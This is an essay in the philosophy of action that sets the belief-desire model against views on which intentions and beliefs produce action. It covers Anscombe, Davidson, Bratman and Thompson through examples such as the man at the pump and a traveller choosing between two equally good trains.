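# Intentions and beliefs as the main sources of action, with wants and duties as what forms intentions

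## The claim that action comes from intentions and beliefs

The philosophy of action asks what an action is and what explains one. Most philosophers in the field agree that explaining an action means saying something about the state of mind of the agent, the one who acts, but they disagree about which states of mind matter. On the belief-desire model, which many call Humean after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, a desire for something and a belief that the action will bring it about are enough to explain the action. On another view, an intention and the agent's beliefs together produce the action. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. Wants and duties matter on this view because they lead the agent to form intentions.

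Suppose that Ruth goes to the dentist on Thursday. On the belief-desire model, her action is fully explained by her desire for clean teeth and her belief that a visit to the dentist will get them clean. On the view that action comes from intentions and beliefs, she goes because she intends to go and believes that her appointment is at ten and that the number 9 bus stops outside. Her desire for clean teeth had led her to form that intention. A duty could have led her to form it instead. For example, she might care little about her teeth but have promised her husband that she would go. Her intention and her beliefs about the appointment and the bus would still explain why she goes.

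The dentist example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, where it supports the extra step. Even if I want clean teeth and believe that this takes a dentist, I won't go until I intend to. Butterfill's lecture slides, *Intention*, add a case in which two desires conflict. Someone wants more money and believes that a new job would bring it, but also wants to take it easy today and believes that this means not getting a new job today. Each desire has its matching belief, so something further has to settle what happens. Butterfill suggests that deliberation settles it by ending in an intention. A defender of the belief-desire model can reply that the stronger desire settles it. These examples therefore make the extra step look natural but don't prove that it is needed.

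### The appeal of the belief-desire model

Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, defends a strict form of the model. He tries to explain, predict and make sense of actions using only beliefs and desires. He holds that intentions, decisions, moods and the like either reduce to those two or belong to another level of explanation. He also offers a small bet that at least half of people without philosophical training would roughly agree, but admits that his sample consists of his children, friends and undergraduates.

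The model is attractive partly because it accounts for every action with just two kinds of state, neither of which has to come with a particular feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that the model identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in generating action. In this sense, Ruth can desire clean teeth without feeling any pang or craving.

The model also fits decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. In its usual form, an agent values an act *a* by adding up over its possible outcomes *o*:

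EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P is the probability of the outcome given the act, U is its utility, meaning how much the agent values it, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest total of P × U over its possible outcomes. Beliefs supply the probabilities and desires supply the utilities, so the formula has no term for intentions. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, builds a psychological version of the same sum. On this account, a desire moves someone towards an action with a force equal to the desire's strength multiplied by how much the person expects the action to raise the chance of satisfying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's desire for healthy teeth has strength 10 and that she thinks a dental visit raises her chance of having them from 0.5 to 0.8. The force towards going is 10 × 0.3, or 3. If her desire for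 a painless morning has strength 4, and she thinks a visit cuts the chance of one from 1 to 0.5, the force against going is 4 × 0.5, or 2, so she goes.

The belief-desire model treats beliefs and desires as real states that cause behaviour. Decision theory supports the model only for someone who already reads utilities and probabilities that way. As Petersson notes, an economist can define preference as a pattern in someone's choices and make no claim about what goes on in the chooser's head.

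Defenders of the model also appeal to what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is like a statement, which is true when it matches the world. A desire is like a command, which is fulfilled when the world changes to match it. If Ruth believes that her appointment is at ten and the card has it at eleven, she should change the belief. If she desires clean teeth and they are dirty, her desire is not mistaken, and her teeth are what should change. The distinction seems to show why action needs both a belief and a desire, since a belief alone does not motivate anyone to act, and a person with only a desire would not know how to fulfil it.

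Philosophers have found it difficult to turn the comparison into a definition. Michael Smith, a leading defender of the Humean view, proposed a test based on what happens when a person perceives that something is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, whereas a desire that it be so tends to last and to dispose the person to make it so. Petersson replies that some desires fade when their object is out of reach, as Hume had noticed, and that others persist while they are being satisfied, as when a happy person wants to stay happy. Other philosophers prefer to say that beliefs *ought* to match the world and that the world *ought* to match desires, but this is also odd, since the world has no obligation to satisfy anyone's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports little sign that a consensus is coming, and Frost (2012) calls direction of fit "a hopeless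 idea".

Even a perfect definition would not decide between the two pictures, because an intention has the same direction of fit as a desire. Ruth fulfils her intention to go to the dentist by going. At most, direction of fit shows that action requires some state that the agent satisfies by changing the world, and either an intention or a desire could be that state.

### Two senses of "want"

In the narrow sense, to want something is to find it appealing, as one wants a holiday, and a person can act without wanting to in this sense. In the broad sense, a want is any state that moves a person to act, including a sense of duty. Philosophers also call a want in this broad sense a pro-attitude, and according to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* they often use "desire" as a technical term for any motivating state. The claim that people always do what they want is close to true by definition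 in the broad sense and plainly false in the narrow one. If Ruth dreads the dentist and goes only because she promised, she wants to go only in the broad sense.

### Three uses of "intention"

We speak of intention in three ways. On Monday Ruth intends to go to the dentist on Thursday, which is an intention for the future. On Thursday she boards the bus with the intention of having her teeth cleaned, which is the intention with which she acts. She also boards the bus intentionally, unlike a passenger who stumbles through the doors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) opens with these three uses and a remark by Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern subject. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has three meanings, and she took the temptation to say so as a sign of how poorly people understand the concept.

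The belief-desire model works well for the intention with which someone acts. To mention Ruth's intention of having her teeth cleaned may just be to mention the desire and belief that led her to take the bus. The model has more difficulty with an intention she has not yet acted on. On Monday, Ruth has done nothing and may do nothing until Thursday, so there is no action to redescribe, yet she is settled on going, unlike someone who merely likes the idea. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, recalls that in 1963 he expected to explain intending to act in terms of acting with an intention and acting intentionally. He came to see intending as the basic notion on which the other two depend.

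The definition of intention as being settled on doing something covers both Monday's state and Thursday's. A person can have an intention without acting on it. Ruth, for example, may lose her nerve on Wednesday night. An intention is *effective* if it brings about the intended action.

### Four separate claims

"Action comes from intentions and beliefs" can mean at least four things.

- The nearest-cause claim: wants and duties lead to action only through an intention, which is the mental state closest to the action.
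- The irreducibility claim: an intention is not just a desire, a belief or a combination of the two.
- The equal-standing claim: a duty can form an intention without help from a separate want. (A duty is anything the agent is required to do by a promise, a role, a rule or morality, whether or not it appeals.)
- The priority claim: what wants and duties are is to be explained through intentions and beliefs, not the other way round.

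People who accept one of these often write as though the others came with it, and mostly they do not. David Velleman's "standard story" of action, from 1992, is a good example. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an agent's desire for an end and belief about the means "jointly cause an intention", and the intention then causes the movements of the body. That is the nearest-cause claim. But the story begins with a desire every time. It gives a duty no way of forming an intention except through a want, so it omits the equal-standing claim, and it makes no attempt to explain what desires are by way of intentions, so it omits the priority claim too. (The label is slippery. Petersson and others use "standard model" for the belief-desire model, with no intention in the middle.)

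Velleman himself thought the story was incomplete. People sometimes disown the desires that move them, and he argued that in such cases the desire and belief do not amount to the agent's taking part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports Alfred Mele's reply that a person who acts on a disowned motive still acts, if defectively, and that the theory was only meant to explain acting intentionally. Mele seems right about the theory's limited aim. Their dispute is over what full self-government requires, and someone could side with either of them and still hold that desire comes before intention and intention before movement.

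One can accept either the irreducibility claim or the nearest-cause claim and reject the other. Sinhababu accepts that there are intentions but denies that they are anything over and above desires. On his account, Ruth intends to have clean teeth if she desires them, believes that a situation will arise in which some behaviour of hers would make them more likely, and is disposed to act on that desire and belief without more reasoning once she believes the situation has arrived. He can therefore agree that wants lead to action only through intentions, since on his view a want becomes an intention when it is ready to produce action. He limits this account to human beings and grants that aliens, angels or artificial intelligences might have intentions made of something else. Michael Thompson accepts the irreducibility claim and rejects the nearest-cause claim. For him, intending is being already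 under way with the action, however little one has done, and is not a mental state. An intention is therefore neither a desire nor a belief, and it is not a mental cause of the action.

Irreducibility also does not imply equal standing. Michael Bratman, whose work on planning did most to establish the irreducibility claim, holds that intentions are a distinct kind of state. Someone could agree with him and still hold, with the Humeans, that nobody forms an intention without a desire. Equal standing, in turn, does not imply priority. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon both hold that a judgement about what is good or obligatory can move a person without any earlier desire, and this view does not require explaining desires through intentions.

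The priority claim does depend on at least part of the irreducibility claim. Anyone who explains desires through intentions cannot also say that intentions are a kind of desire, because the explanation would be circular. This dependence makes the priority claim the most demanding of the four.

The equal-standing claim is the most vulnerable to the ambiguity of "want". A Humean will say that Ruth, who keeps her promises, must desire to keep them, or her promise would not move her. This is true in the broad sense of "want", but it doesn't count against the equal-standing claim, because her "desire" may be no more than the fact that her promise moves her. The real question is whether there is always a desire that is separate from recognizing the duty and helps produce the action, as the Humean needs.

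Some of the four claims are more widely accepted than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists in the philosophy of action now widely accept the irreducibility claim, that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs. The view that intentions consist of desires and beliefs remains fairly widespread in ethics, the philosophy of mind and other fields. The priority claim is much more unusual than the irreducibility claim.

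No single author holds the whole view, but Robert Brandom comes closest. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (1998), he reverses the Humean order by starting with beliefs and intentions and trying to explain desires and other pro-attitudes in terms of them. He also denies that an obligation needs an accompanying desire to give someone a reason to act. He therefore supports the claims of priority and equal standing, along with the irreducibility that priority requires. He only partly supports the nearest-cause claim. He allows that an intention sometimes comes before the action and helps to produce it, but he thinks that in other cases performing the action may itself be the intending, which leaves no earlier state to be the cause.

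One of these claims can be true while another is false, so evidence for one may have little bearing on another, and the eight cases below test different claims. Anscombe's man at the pump tests the nearest-cause claim by raising the question of whether intentions cause actions at all. Health studies test the same claim by measuring how often people do what they intend. A traveller with two equally good routes tests the irreducibility claim, as does a navigation game in which experimenters look for signs that players commit to a goal. The bank employee's necktie, Brandom's own example, tests the priority claim. Two cases test the equal-standing claim, one about someone who pays a bar bill without wanting to and the other about a software agent whose designers had to rank obligations against intentions and desires. The last case, which involves two video games and a watered plant, concerns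 what an agent is trying to do and challenges both the nearest-cause and irreducibility claims.

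## Anscombe's man at the pump, and whether intentions cause actions

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines a man moving his arm up and down at a pump that sends water to a house. The water is poisoned, and the people in the house run the government. The man knows all this and hopes that better people will take over once they are dead. Anscombe asks which of the many things he is doing are intentional.

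Anscombe describes a man working a pump, who is filling a house's water tank, poisoning the people who drink from it, and wearing out his shoes. She treats these as different descriptions of one action. A simpler example of hers, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* retells for students, is a man sawing a plank that belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but he may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. He can therefore saw a plank intentionally and saw Smith's plank unintentionally. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally.

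### The question "Why?"

Anscombe's test is to ask the man why he is doing something, where "Why?" is a request for his reason for acting. If he replies that he wasn't aware of doing it, as he presumably would about his shoes, the question does not apply, and he is not acting intentionally under that description. The question also doesn't apply to some involuntary movements, such as the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep. It does apply when someone answers "for no particular reason", because that person accepts the question but has no reason to offer.

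When asked why he is moving his arm, the man says he is doing it to work the pump. When asked why he is working the pump, he says it is to get water to the house, and when asked why he is doing that, he says it is to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives the intention with which he is doing what the previous answer described. Millgram (2026) compares these descriptions to nested Russian dolls in *The Intention of Intention*.

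The agent's own idea of how one thing brings about another limits the series. Nobody can be going upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the basement. The man at the pump hopes that the deaths will lead to a utopia, but he has no working idea of how they will, so the series ends before "bringing about utopia", which doesn't describe what he is doing. Anscombe is describing an order among the descriptions, and that order holds whatever the man is thinking about while he pumps.

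He can also say what he is doing without looking, whereas a bystander has to watch him to find out. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and she borrowed from Thomas Aquinas the remark that such knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". The word "cause" is misleading here. She meant what Aristotle called a formal cause, the arrangement that makes something the kind of thing it is, as the arrangement of bricks makes them a house. The man's grasp of how the pumping serves the poisoning makes his arm movement an intentional poisoning. It isn't an earlier event that set his arm going. (Scholars disagree about whether she thought it was a cause in the ordinary sense as well.)

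Davidson later described a case that challenges the idea that people must know what they are intentionally doing. Someone presses hard while writing on a page to make ten carbon copies, and doubts that all ten will be legible. If they all come out, he made ten legible copies intentionally, though while writing he didn't know he was making them. Some of Anscombe's followers have responded to such objections by proposing a weaker requirement than hers.

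### Why Anscombe saw no need for a separate state

Suppose that an intention is an extra feature that turns an ordinary movement into an intentional one. Without it, the muscles of the man at the pump only tighten and relax. The intention must also make his movement intentional under the right descriptions, so that he is poisoning people intentionally and wearing out his shoes unintentionally. But if the intention is separate from the movement, it is hard to see what stops it from making the movement intentional under any description at all. Millgram points out the absurd result that a person chopping vegetables at a kitchen counter could, with the right intention added, be commuting or enlisting in the army.

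Millgram is sympathetic to Anscombe but finds this argument weak. Bratman and others who think of intentions as mental states hold that an intention directs the movement, so it cannot be attached to just anything, as a label could. A state that directs someone's chopping has to fit the knife, the vegetables and what the person has done so far. Anscombe also argues that intentions cannot be mental states like beliefs and wishes, because people can have beliefs and wishes about the past but nobody can intend it. The same reply works here, because if the function of an intention is to direct action, it can only concern what someone is still able to do.

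Anscombe's arguments therefore don't rule out intentions as mental states, though they make such states harder to describe. The intention of the man at the pump has to include some understanding of how moving his arm works the pump and how pumping will poison the people in the house, so it can't be just an impulse to move his arm.

### Davidson's reply in 1963

Davidson accepted much of this in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He does one thing, which can be described in four ways, and his reason for flipping the switch is not a reason for alerting the prowler. But he disagreed with Anscombe and other philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein about how the reason explains the action.

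He called the explanation a *primary reason*, which has two parts:

- a pro-attitude towards actions with a certain property
- a belief that this action, under the description in question, has that property.

When a man flips a switch to turn on the light, he wants to do something that turns on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so. The man at the pump favours actions that bring down the government and believes that pumping this water is one of them.

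The pro-attitude can be almost anything that counts in favour of acting for the person who has it. Davidson mentions a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who never believes it is worth doing, even when he gives in. In another of his examples, James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother. James may enjoy pleasing her or may think it his duty, and we can't tell which from the intention alone. So even in 1963 a duty could take the place of a desire in Davidson's explanation, as long as James had adopted it as an attitude of his own.

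Davidson then argued that the primary reason causes the action. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make his trip reasonable, but suppose he went for the haircut. Merely having that reason doesn't explain why it was the one he acted on, since he had the other reason too. According to Davidson, the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go, and the other pair did not.

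Larry could usually tell Anscombe why he went, but people make mistakes about their own motives, especially when they prefer one motive to another. In Davidson's example, someone poisons Charles and thinks he is doing it to spare Charles pain, when he also wants Charles out of the way. He may be wrong about which motive moved him. If he can be wrong, something other than his answer must make one of them the real reason.

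Philosophers now call this Davidson's Challenge, and some have tried to meet it without appealing to causes. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon look at what the person would have done if things had been different. Suppose Mary eats some asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. On their test, she ate it for her health if she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it were unhealthy. The test works for Mary but looks unreliable in general. Another diner might eat asparagus for her health but would have eaten it for the taste had it been unhealthy. The test wrongly implies that she did not eat it for her health. A causal account easily avoids this mistake, because her concern for her health caused her to eat, even though the taste would have been enough without it. Davidson's argument therefore still gives good grounds for thinking that *something* in the agent's mind causes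 the action.

Davidson also answered objections to treating reasons as causes. A. I. Melden had argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn without a desire or intention to signal. Davidson replied that such logical connections hold between descriptions and don't prevent one thing from causing another. The sun causes sunburn even though sunburn is by definition caused by the sun. Others objected that causes require laws and that no strict law connects wanting a haircut with visiting a barber. But someone who sees a rock break a window knows that the rock broke it without needing a law that predicts which blows will break which windows.

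In 1963 Davidson did not treat intentions as causes. He held that "the intention of pleasing his mother" is *syncategorematic*, meaning that the phrase contributes to the sentence without naming anything. Saying that James went to church with that intention describes his going more fully, by giving its primary reason. The intention is "neither event, attitude, disposition, nor object". Davidson and Anscombe then agreed that acting with an intention does not involve a separate state of intending. They disagreed about whether desires and beliefs cause actions, and neither held the nearest-cause claim, on which wants and duties lead to action only through an intention.

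### Why he changed his mind

Davidson's "Intending" (1978) begins with someone who intends to build a squirrel house. The person may not have deliberated about it and may never start building. Davidson called this pure intending. As with Ruth on Monday, there is no action yet that we could redescribe by giving a reason.

Davidson thought it would be incredible to keep his old account for actions and add a new one for pure intending. When a man digs a pit with the intention of trapping a tiger, it's plausible enough that nothing is going on except a desire, a belief and some digging. But a man who intends to trap a tiger and hasn't started digging must be in some state, and it would be strange if that state had no role once he started. Davidson also gives the smaller example of writing the word "action". When he has written only the *a*, his attitude to the rest of the word seems just the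 same as it was before he wrote anything. So the state involved in pure intending is also present while he writes, and in almost any action that takes time.

Davidson went on to identify this state with a kind of judgement that the action is desirable, a proposal Bratman later attacked. The argument from pure intending doesn't depend on that proposal, and it doesn't show that an intention comes before every intentional action. Davidson says that often none does.

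### The climber who lets go

Davidson had already found that a movement caused by an intention, or by a desire and belief, might not be intentional. In a 1973 essay, he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hold loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this *deviant causation*.

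The deviance can also come later, between the movement and its result. Davidson borrowed an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man shot intentionally, but most people would hesitate to say that he killed intentionally. One plausible repair is to require events to follow the agent's plan at least roughly, and the killer hadn't planned the stampede. The climber's case is harder to handle because he never gets as far as acting.

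The problem remains even if an intention comes between the desire and the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him nervous, and the nerves make him shake. He shakes because he intends to, but he doesn't shake intentionally. The nearest-cause claim therefore needs an account of the right kind of causing as much as Davidson's earlier theory did.

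Alfred Mele suggests that forming an intention must be the *proximate* cause of the action, with nothing in between. This correctly implies that the climber did not let go intentionally, because he never formed an intention to let go. It also gives the right result if he does decide to let go, and horror at his decision then loosens his hands before he can carry it out. But in every ordinary action, nerve impulses come between the decision and the movement. Mele's defenders have to explain why intervening horror keeps an action from being intentional when intervening nerve impulses do not, which is close to the question they started with.

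Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith look instead at whether the movement is sensitive to feedback. The unnerved climber's hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch that made letting go useless. A climber who was letting go on purpose would have pulled harder against the stickier rope, and perhaps not bothered if he had seen the latch. This seems a better account of what went wrong, but quick actions make it hard to say how much sensitivity to require. *Disjunctivism about Intending*, a paper that rejects the causal approach, considers someone who grabs a ball as it flies past. He is unlikely to try another way of catching it if reaching out fails, and the first hitch may end the attempt. His arm does adjust to the speed of the ball, though he isn't aware of it. Requiring conscious adjustment would wrongly exclude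 the catch, but accepting unconscious adjustment risks counting the reflexes of a man who stumbles and recovers his balance as actions.

Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens, and that causal theorists were wrong to look at what came before. Kieran Setiya similarly requires that the desire keep guiding the behaviour after starting it. The climber's desire frightens him but doesn't guide how his hands then move, so his case doesn't meet this requirement. Guidance also explains why no list of earlier causes could be enough. But someone may deliberately release a rope in a fraction of a second, before anything needs correcting. Guidance must then include being ready to intervene, which brings back the difficulties about feedback. Guidance also can't simply mean intentional control, or the definition would be circular, so its defenders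 hope to explain it by kinds of guidance that occur outside intentional action.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, and some of Anscombe's followers think there isn't one. Davidson himself despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions, but he still held that they do cause them. He could consistently hold this because the climber example shows only that nobody has managed to define intentional action by its causes. When a climber lets go on purpose, something in his mind may still cause him to do so. Sarah Paul has argued that the rival accounts face problems much like the climber example.

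### Intending as being on the way

Michael Thompson, the best known of the present-day Anscombeans, prefers to start from the way we often explain one thing a person is doing by another, rather than from mental states. For example, a man is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette. Thompson calls this a *naive* explanation. In the *sophisticated* version, the man is breaking eggs because he intends or wants to make an omelette. Most philosophers treat the sophisticated version as the real explanation and the naive one as a loose way of putting it.

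Thompson thinks they have this backwards, and he compares their mistake to one about money. In a passage that the blog post *Breaking News* (2009) reproduces, he points out that credit and money presuppose barter, but not the reverse. It would be absurd to insist that two people who swap goods are really each buying, paying, lending and cancelling a debt at once. He thinks it is similarly wrong to find a hidden mental state behind the action whenever someone breaks eggs because they are making an omelette. In his view, someone who intends to make the omelette is already on the way to making it.

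This is less strange than it sounds, because people can be doing things they never finish. If a car hits someone who has just stepped off the kerb, he was crossing the road. English even lets us say on Monday that Ruth is going to the dentist on Thursday. There is also no obvious point where intending stops and acting begins. The cook decides on an omelette, checks what is in the fridge, buys milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs, and these all look like stages of one activity. Russell (2020), in *Intention as action under development*, says intention stands to action as a tadpole stands to a frog. Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, adds that actions have parts whose role is to coordinate the rest, so coordination doesn't require a mental state of intending either.

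The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Thompson's two main arguments. The first is that explaining something by an action fits closely with explaining it by an intention. If the cook is breaking eggs *because* he is making an omelette, it seems to follow that he is breaking them because he intends to make one. He can also intend to buy milk because he is making an omelette, or because he intends to make one. If intending is being on the way to acting, these explanations belong together because they all explain one stretch of progress by another. The second argument is that, grammatically, we intend *to do* things. "I intend to go home" has no good translation of the form "I intend that…". For example, "I intend that I will be going home" suggests that the speaker does not care about getting there. If intending is being on the way to doing something, then what we intend has to be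 something we can do.

A defender of mental states can accept both observations. An intention might be a state whose role is to guide what it represents, and only things a person can do can be guided in that way. The fit between the explanations is harder to account for, but Thompson has not shown that a defender can't do it. His own view also has trouble with intentions that involve no progress, such as intending to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. Thompson can call this a very early stage of blinking, but stretching "being on the way" to cover such cases makes it less informative.

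Mistakes are a more serious difficulty for Thompson's theory. A woman intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. If she is not on the way to doing what she intends, the theory is false. If she is, then she is on the way to something that is no longer possible, and Thompson has to explain what makes that her destination when she is walking somewhere else. The obvious answer is that she intends it, but Thompson can't give that answer if her progress is supposed to explain her intention.

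Many ordinary intentions also don't pick out a single action that someone could be on the way to doing. A man walking home intends not to be hit by a car. At dinner he intends to have a drink or dessert, but not both. He intends to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. If there is something on, he can read nothing and still not fail to do what he intended. A mental state can easily have "not", "or" and "if" in its content, as beliefs do, but Thompson needs some other way to account for these intentions.

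The alternative in *Disjunctivism about Intending* handles the wrong turn better. On this view, someone who acts with the intention of doing something is either doing it intentionally or making some kind of failed attempt to do it intentionally, and the two cases share no state of intention. The lost woman is failing to walk home by the shortest route. This sounds right, but the view treats intentional action as basic and uses it to explain intending. Someone who wanted to know what makes an action intentional would need another account or have to accept that there is no further answer.

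### What "antecedent" can mean

Philosophers often call the mental states behind an action its antecedents, which suggests that they come first and then cause it. This fits Ruth's case well enough, since on Monday she intends to go to the dentist, and she goes on Thursday. Thompson can agree that her intention comes first, but he means that it is an early part of the action itself.

The word fits less well when someone spontaneously waves to a friend. John Searle calls the intention in such a case an *intention in action*. It need not exist before the wave, and it may keep the wave going as a flame keeps water boiling. The nearest-cause claim allows this, because the state closest to an action doesn't have to come before it. Ruth's promise or her desire for clean teeth can come before her intention even when the intention and the action begin together.

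The man who grabs the passing ball is a harder case, since he seems to have no plan beforehand and not much of one while he reaches. Bratman suggests that he may be following a standing policy of protecting himself from flying objects, but this can't be right for someone who has never had anything fly at him before. Either the man's intention consists of little more than reaching for the ball on purpose, or people sometimes act intentionally without an intention. If they do, the nearest-cause claim is true of the pump and the dentist but not of everything people do intentionally.

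## A traveller with two equally good routes, and what intentions add to desires

Suppose Leila is going to stay with her sister on Saturday and can take either of two trains, one along the coast and one inland. They cost the same, take the same time and pass through country she likes equally, and she would much rather take either than stay at home. On Monday she picks the coastal train. She books a ticket on Tuesday, packs on Wednesday, and on Thursday arranges for her friend Omar to join her partway. Omar lives between the two lines and could just as easily have joined her on the inland train.

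She is like the donkey in an old story associated with the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. The donkey starves midway between two equally tempting bales of hay. In Bratman's version, described in Tolvanen's *Intentions in tension* (2019), a driver heading for San Francisco must choose between Route 101 and Route 280. People usually manage to choose in such cases, and philosophers disagree about whether desires and beliefs are enough to explain how.

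### Picking, booking, packing and meeting

Leila's desire to see her sister and her beliefs about the trains explain why she takes a train, but not why she takes the coastal one, because they favour the inland one just as much. In decision theory the two acts have the same expected utility, so a rational agent may choose either. This isn't yet a problem for the belief-desire model. Perhaps the coastal train came first on the timetable, and that gave her a slight inclination towards it which passed a moment later.

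What she does on Tuesday is harder to explain. A coastal ticket is useful only if she is going to take the coastal train. She still likes the two trains equally, so her preferences give her just as much reason to buy an inland ticket. The only difference is that she has picked the coastal train. Suppose also that she can cancel the ticket for free. Otherwise her desires would change as soon as she paid, because switching would waste money.

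On Wednesday she packs sandwiches, because the coastal train sells no food, and doesn't pack the thick coat she would need on the unheated inland train. Her belief that she will be on the coastal train on Saturday seems enough to explain this. She would have packed the same things if her employer had chosen the coastal train for her.

On Thursday she tells Omar where to board. Switching routes after that would leave him on the platform and would probably break a promise. Both a desire and a duty now favour the coastal train, so the belief-desire model can explain her choice without special difficulty.

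The belief-desire explanation therefore leaves only a fairly short period unexplained, from when Leila picks a train until switching would leave her worse off. During that time she treats the choice as settled even though she still thinks the trains are equally good.

### Davidson's all-out judgement

By 1978 Davidson accepted that someone like Leila is in a distinct state before she acts, and he tried to say what that state is. He began with desire. Someone who wants something sweet thinks that eating something sweet is desirable. If she thought this of every act of eating something sweet, she would contradict herself about a poisoned sweet, because eating it would be desirable as sweet and undesirable as poisonous. Her desire must instead correspond to the judgement that an act is desirable *in so far as* it is an act of eating something sweet. Davidson called such judgements *prima facie*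 and thought that felt duties and obligations correspond to judgements of the same kind.

It would not be reasonable to do something just because it has one good feature. According to Davidson, a person who acts has also judged that the good feature is enough to act on, and so that the act is simply desirable. He called this an *all-out* judgement. On his later theory, an intention for the future is an all-out judgement that some future act of one's own is desirable, given what one now believes about the future. He compared it to an interim report. Someone who intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow assumes she will be hungry, and she may drop the intention if she isn't. The theory also separates intending from wanting. Davidson wanted to go to London the following week but did not intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wanted more.

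A difficulty for this theory is *akrasia*, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best to do. A smoker may conclude that she ought to quit and then decide to carry on. Davidson's answer was that her conclusion is conditional. She judges quitting better *given all the considerations she has taken into account*, which doesn't contradict an all-out judgement that smoking is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this has convinced few people. It seems possible to see that the balance of reasons favours quitting, understand that quitting is therefore better, and still not intend to quit.

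### Bratman's objection

Leila isn't akratic, since she has no view about which train is better. In 1985 Bratman used cases like hers to ask what an all-out judgement compares an act with. *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* (Ulatowski 2021) sets out the argument using Bratman's example of someone who can visit one of two equally attractive bookshops but not both. The argument works the same way for the trains.

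People often decide on one option while thinking another just as good. If intending to take a train meant judging it better than every alternative, Leila couldn't intend to take either the coastal train or the inland one, because she judges neither better than the other.

Suppose instead that intending to take the coastal train means judging it at least as good as every alternative. Leila judges this of both the coastal and the inland train, so she intends to take each, knowing that she can't take both. Bratman holds that rational intentions *agglomerate*. If it is rational to intend A and, at the same time, to intend B, it should also be possible and rational to intend A and B together. Zhu (2010), in *On the principle of intention agglomeration*, refines this principle and defends it against counterexamples.

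Davidson could add that Leila must also have picked the coastal train, but then taking it is her intention because she picked it, rather than because of any judgement about how desirable it is.

Eugene Chislenko accepts that nobody can intend one of two options while judging them equal. He suggests that people in this position let themselves drift, without intending to, until one option stands out. The donkey, for example, may find itself slightly closer to one of the bales. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't help when the options are too different to count as exactly equal. Someone may think a week's walking neither better nor worse than a week by the sea, and still think so if the walking were ten pounds cheaper. Philosophers call such options *on a par*. People do choose between them, even though drifting towards a small advantage won't settle the choice.

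Ulatowski thinks Bratman's own theory does no better, because having a plan doesn't show that the chosen option is the right one. In his example, Colleen plans to buy a bottle of Pepsi from the left-hand row in a shop that usually has two rows, and then finds three. Her plan doesn't cover this, and Ulatowski concludes that a plan she can abandon on the spot has no purpose. This seems to ask too much of a plan, since there is no right bottle for her to find, and a plan can be useful on most days even if a surprise occasionally upsets it. But Bratman doesn't explain how someone comes to pick one of two equal options, and his theory is mainly about what happens after the choice.

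### The planning theory

Bratman starts from the idea that people are planning creatures who often settle matters in advance. They do this because they can't weigh everything afresh at each moment, and the moment of action is often a bad time to think. Settling matters early also lets them carry out projects with many stages and lets other people rely on them. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) calls the ability to plan a "universal means" because it helps people pursue almost any goal. The plans are usually partial. On Monday, Leila decides which train to take, but she leaves the decision about sandwiches until Wednesday.

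Intentions are the elements of such plans. Bratman (1987) sets out the theory at length and describes three facts about intentions that he thinks desires and beliefs can't explain.

Intentions control conduct, whereas desires only influence it. Bratman might want to go to the library at noon more than he wants to do anything else, notice that it is noon, and still stop to think about whether to go. If he intends to go, he normally just goes.

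Intentions also resist reconsideration. Once he has decided on the library, he doesn't keep wondering about a concert unless something new comes up. The driver to San Francisco shows why this matters. He picks Route 101, which means turning right at Page Mill Road. When he gets there the two routes are still equally good, so if he had only his desires and beliefs to go on, he might compare them again and go either way. Because he has an intention, he turns right. (Experimenters have since tested whether players of a navigation game stick to one of two equal goals in this way.)

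Finally, intentions lead people to reason about how to carry them out. A person who intends to take a bus to the library goes on to consider which bus. Intentions also rule out conflicting options. If a neighbour offers Leila a lift to the shops on Saturday morning, she can turn it down without comparing a trip to the shops with a visit to her sister, because she will be on a train. Computer scientists have built logics for software agents around this kind of commitment.

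### What rationality requires of intentions

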